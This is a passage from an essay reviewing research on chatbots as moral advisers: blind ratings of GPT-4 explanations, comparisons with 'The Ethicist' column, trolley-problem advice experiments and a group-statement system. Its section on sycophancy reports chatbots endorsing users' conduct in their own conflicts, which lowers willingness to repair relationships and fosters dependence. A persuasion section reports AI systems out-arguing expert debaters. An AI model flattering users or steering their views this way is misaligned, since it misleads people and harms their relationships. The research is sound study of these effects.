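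Lara and Deckers object that the user is still too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the results, and nothing encourages her to question those values. This is a serious weakness if the aim is moral progress, since a user with mistaken values would just apply them more consistently. It matters much less for choices about cups and eggs, where people want facts more than debate. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that couples could share their values through the adviser, which could then remind someone booking a restaurant that his partner is vegetarian. If it did the same for disagreements about money or children, the couple might stop having conversations they need.

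### One more position to argue with

A machine's answer might also add to the debate rather than end it. Advice columnists have told strangers how to behave for generations, and their readers have enjoyed disagreeing with them. A couple can read a chatbot's view of their quarrel together and decide that it missed the point. This only works if they see the answer as one opinion with reasons behind it, and if each of them can reply. If one partner presents it at the end of an argument as proof that she was right, it is more likely to stop the conversation or lead to a worse argument.

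Lazar and Manuali think language models could help most in what they call the informal public sphere, where people talk, look for information and form opinions outside official procedures. Models could translate or simplify a public debate for someone who struggles with the language, or select posts for a social media feed to discourage extremism. Lazar and Manuali do not trust current models to do this, but they expect researchers can train and test models for it. Talat and colleagues have more reason to worry about this part of public life, because much of the dissent that changes moral norms begins there, before any vote.

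How machine verdicts affect moral debate will depend partly on which arguments people could hear without the machine. A chatbot may give a gay teenager whose family and church condemn homosexuality arguments that nobody around him would offer, and he can use them when he talks with his family. A chatbot trained only on the views of his town would repeat what he already hears at home.

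## Experiments on how people respond to machine moral advice

A chatbot's moral views can add to or end a debate only if people take them seriously. When researchers ask in general terms, most people say they would rather get moral advice from a person than from a machine. But many people who see a machine's advice rate it as highly as a person's, and many change their own answers after reading it.

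### Blind ratings

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked whether people prefer a machine's moral explanations when they don't know who wrote them. They had 68 students on an introductory philosophy course and GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT at the time, explain in a few sentences why the act in each of ten short scenarios was or was not wrong. In one scenario, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. In another, someone wears a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers used the best student answer to each scenario but took GPT-4's first reply. Then 286 American adults, recruited to resemble the population, compared the two answers to each scenario.

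Participants agreed more with GPT-4's explanations than with the student's, and rated their author as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous. They saw no clear difference in compassion or bias. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. Over the ten pairs, the median participant picked GPT-4 as more intelligent three more times than the student, and as more trustworthy only one more time.

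Before the researchers mentioned machines, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the answers. After learning that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, the median participant picked out the chatbot's answer seven times out of ten. GPT-4 therefore failed a test of whether it could pass for a person, possibly because its answers were too good. About 70% of participants said they had noticed differences in word choice, and the same share mentioned differences in length.

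Explaining why armed robbery is wrong is much easier than advising someone with a real problem, and most people would not choose first-year philosophy students as advisers. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to the model's writing style, which would mean that participants were partly rating the prose.

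*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a separate study, 501 raters also slightly preferred explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those of a representative sample of Americans.

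Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) raise this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* and avoid it by using 20 columns that appeared after the release of GPT-4, the model they used. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their judges were 100 people from an online platform, 69 business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy.

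When judges rated one piece of advice at a time, they found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. When they saw both and had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, which is too few to infer much about what experts in general would prefer.

High ratings do not show that the advice is sound. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be sceptical of such comparisons, given how difficult the column's questions are. Maximilian Maier, who has studied biases in language models' moral answers, warned readers of PsyPost against relying on such advice uncritically. He and his colleagues found that models favour doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. The models also tended to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, which people did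 not. A woman who asks whether she should leave her husband might therefore get different advice from one who asks whether she should stay, and a rater who sees only one of the replies cannot notice the inconsistency.

### What people say they trust

Myers and Everett reported in 2025 that people trust a human moral adviser more than an artificial one, even when both give identical advice. People also expect artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more likely to recommend whatever has the best overall results, and they distrust advisers who reason this way.

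Meincke and his co-authors tested whether this distrust persists once people see the advice. They divided 642 people from an online platform into three groups and showed each person five of the 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to decide | Choices favouring the human |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
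| The dilemma and both replies, with their sources | Which reply was more useful | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both replies, without their sources | Which reply was more useful | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that aversion to machine advice falls sharply once people see how good it is. But the first group also answered a different question from the other two. Someone in trouble may want to hear from a person, for the reasons Gaita gives, and still admit that the machine wrote the more useful paragraph. Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and there, identifying the human author shifted about seven choices in a hundred toward the human's advice.

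Researchers have also let people question Delphi, either through a humanlike robot or on a web page. Participants gave both versions high scores for moral competence, but the lack of any justification for the verdicts counted against them. They considered Delphi trustworthy, yet hesitated to say they would rely on such a system in future. In other experiments, people followed an adviser they said they didn't much trust, so ratings of trust are evidently not the same as willingness to take advice.

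### Contradictory advice about a trolley

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed only the wording of the question, but got answers both for and against the sacrifice, and kept three of each. A week later they recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each person one of the six answers. Participants then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

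People's judgements moved towards the advice in both versions. In the footbridge version, the majority view depended on which advice people had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference.

Participants did not seem to realise how much the advice had affected them. Eighty per cent said they would have given the same answer without it, but the answers they said they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read, so some of them must have been wrong. Only 67% thought that other participants would have answered the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

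The analysis covers only the 767 people who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance because they wanted to study the effect of advice that people had understood. But people who forget which way the advice went were probably less influenced by it, so the effect on everyone who read it may well be smaller. Because there was no group without advice, the results also can't show whether both kinds of advice moved people or only one did.

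Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan with advice from GPT-4 and added an unadvised group. Of the 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice on one of four tasks, including the two trolley dilemmas, and a little over 100 people saw each version of the advice. Advice from GPT-4 or a supposed expert changed answers about pulling the switch but had no detectable effect on answers about pushing the stranger.

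The most striking result from the American experiment did not recur. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotions, such as the horror of pushing someone, are harder to change. The country, the model and the text of the advice also differed, and the unadvised group came from an earlier survey in which people did all four tasks. Ikeda also found that people who have trouble making decisions, and who tend to reconsider them, were more open to advice from either source. Their trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them.

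### An uncle and a laptop

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used problems that somebody might really put to a chatbot, rather than trolley problems, which few people ever face. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Landes had previously argued for "inspiration machines" that help people think for themselves, and the paper's three experiments tested whether people use a chatbot's advice in that way or simply defer to it.

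In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a doctorate. Each participant received either only selfish advice or only altruistic advice, and marked their view on a 100-point scale from one option to the other. Those who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who received altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the chatbot, but his name did not make the advice more persuasive.

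The second experiment gave 490 people direct experience of a good or bad adviser. They first answered the dilemmas alone, then asked their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When someone asked the useless version how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then returned to one of the dilemmas and read advice on it, which was the same whichever version they had used.

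Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Yet its advice on the dilemma was about as persuasive as the good version's. Among those who had used the good version, selfish advice moved answers by about 18 points and altruistic advice by about 6. Most had started near the altruistic end and had less room to move that way, so the difference does not necessarily mean that people welcome an excuse to be selfish.

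The third experiment tested whether people weigh an adviser's reasons, even if they ignore its record. All 663 participants received a selfish recommendation. One group also read plausible reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another group read text of similar length that only restated the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons involving sentient laptops, aliens and fortune-telling squirrels.

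The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and adding plausible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. This conflicts with participants' own accounts, since those who had read plausible reasons reported more often that the reasons had made them rethink.

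A less worrying explanation is that people already knew the plausible reasons. Anyone deciding between $200 and $300 already knows that the larger sum buys more. A reason that gave them new information, such as "your uncle has already told his daughter she can have the laptop", might have had much more effect. The experiment could also easily have missed a small effect of the reasons. But a recommendation without reasons did change people's answers, which is hard to explain without some deference.

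*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, by the team behind the first trolley experiment, also found that adding an argument to a recommendation did not make it more influential. Its participants read screenshots about a single trolley dilemma, and advice with an argument was longer than advice without one, a complication that the laptop experiments avoided.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

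In these experiments the researchers decided what the advice would be, but in ordinary use the user's account of a quarrel affects what the chatbot says. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the effects of a sycophantic model, which tended to endorse the user's conduct, with those of a model that did not. In one of its experiments, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives.

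People who had used the sycophantic model were less willing to try to resolve the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings therefore have an incentive to build chatbots that flatter people, even if the flattery harms users' relationships.

The researchers looked for a cause in the replies. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. The researchers had not set out to test this idea, so the analysis was exploratory, but it fits the complaint that a chatbot gets only one side of the story.

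To test whether chatbots side with people who are in the wrong, researchers have taken posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which users condemned the poster, and counted how often a chatbot excused the same conduct. This method assumes that the forum's verdict is correct, which Delphi's critics would not accept. A chatbot that disagrees with the forum may have been too kind, but it is also possible that the forum was too harsh.

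The experiment on people's own conflicts doesn't rely on Reddit, but it assumes that less willingness to repair a relationship is a bad result, which is true only if the user ought to repair it. Someone whose partner has been cruel may be right not to apologise, and a chatbot that tells her so isn't necessarily flattering her. Across many ordinary quarrels, though, users are unlikely to be nearly always the innocent party. The experiment also compares two chatbots with each other, so it can't show that either is worse than a loyal friend, who may take sides just as readily.

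### Persuasion by newer systems

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old in 2026. Much more recent evidence on persuasion comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and their collaborators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

This June 2026 preprint compares AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

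The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus. In a follow-up, experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost unless the AI was limited to human writing speed and message length, in which case they could tie with it. The researchers therefore attribute the advantage mainly to how much information an AI system can produce quickly.

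That explanation can be consistent with the laptop experiments, where plausible reasons added little to a bare recommendation, because there are few facts to cite about an uncle and a laptop but dozens to cite about a public policy. A long list of facts may also persuade people because it looks well informed, even if they don't weigh each one. All the conversations were in text, so they don't show how an AI system would compare with a skilled speaker in the same room.

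The preprint is better evidence of what a campaigner or developer could achieve by promoting a moral view through a chatbot than of what chatbots do when people ask them for advice. An AI system in a persuasion contest is meant to change someone's mind, which is not normally a chatbot's task when a user consults it about her father's care.

### A machine that drafts a group's statement

All these experiments involve one person and one adviser. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and others at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system for groups, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It does not issue a verdict of its own. It tries to write a statement that people who disagree could all accept, in the following steps:

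1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to select the draft with the best overall support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

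Several thousand people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the process than before it. The revised statements also took account of what the minority had said, rather than simply repeating the majority's opinion.

A preference of 56% is a fairly small majority, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. A trained mediator also does things the system did not attempt, such as correcting a false claim or helping two people understand why they are angry. Group members read statements and wrote criticisms but did not talk to one another, so they could reach agreement without dealing with an opponent, an experience that Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself.

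It is also unclear whether less division is good. A measure of agreement would rise if two neighbours learned that they both want young people to have more say in local politics. It would also rise if a well-written compromise merely made a sound objection look unreasonable, which would leave the group worse off. Still, unlike Delphi, this system makes disagreement part of the procedure and lets members see their criticisms change the text.

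### Effects over months and years

The experiments have measured several short-term effects that critics fear. A machine's advice can change a person's stated moral judgement, people may underestimate this influence, and a flattering chatbot can make people less willing to repair a conflict. It is much less clear how long these changes last. Landes and his co-authors think the changes they observed may fade quickly, because participants did not seem to have engaged with the reasons.

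Changes of belief can last longer outside ethics. Landes and colleagues report that in 2024 Costello and others had people discuss a conspiracy theory with ChatGPT. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and had not significantly recovered two months later. Those conversations lasted several turns and concerned questions of fact, so the effect of four sentences about a laptop may not last as long.

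The evidence on dependence comes mainly from what people say they will do. A participant who says after one conversation that she would use a flattering chatbot again may never do so, or may start consulting it about every conflict. The experiments described here did not follow people long enough to show which happens, and they did not test for moral deskilling.

These experiments also don't establish whether moral opinion is becoming more uniform, because advice can influence people without making them agree. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT gave contradictory advice about the trolley problem, so it would have pushed users in different directions. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer could make opinion more uniform, as could a bias that many models share, such as the preference for inaction that Maier and his colleagues found.

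The fear that machine verdicts displace debate is even harder to test in this way. Most participants read a dilemma alone and marked an answer on a screen, with nobody to talk to about it. Their answers show that advice can change a judgement, but not whether they would have discussed the problem with anyone without the machine.
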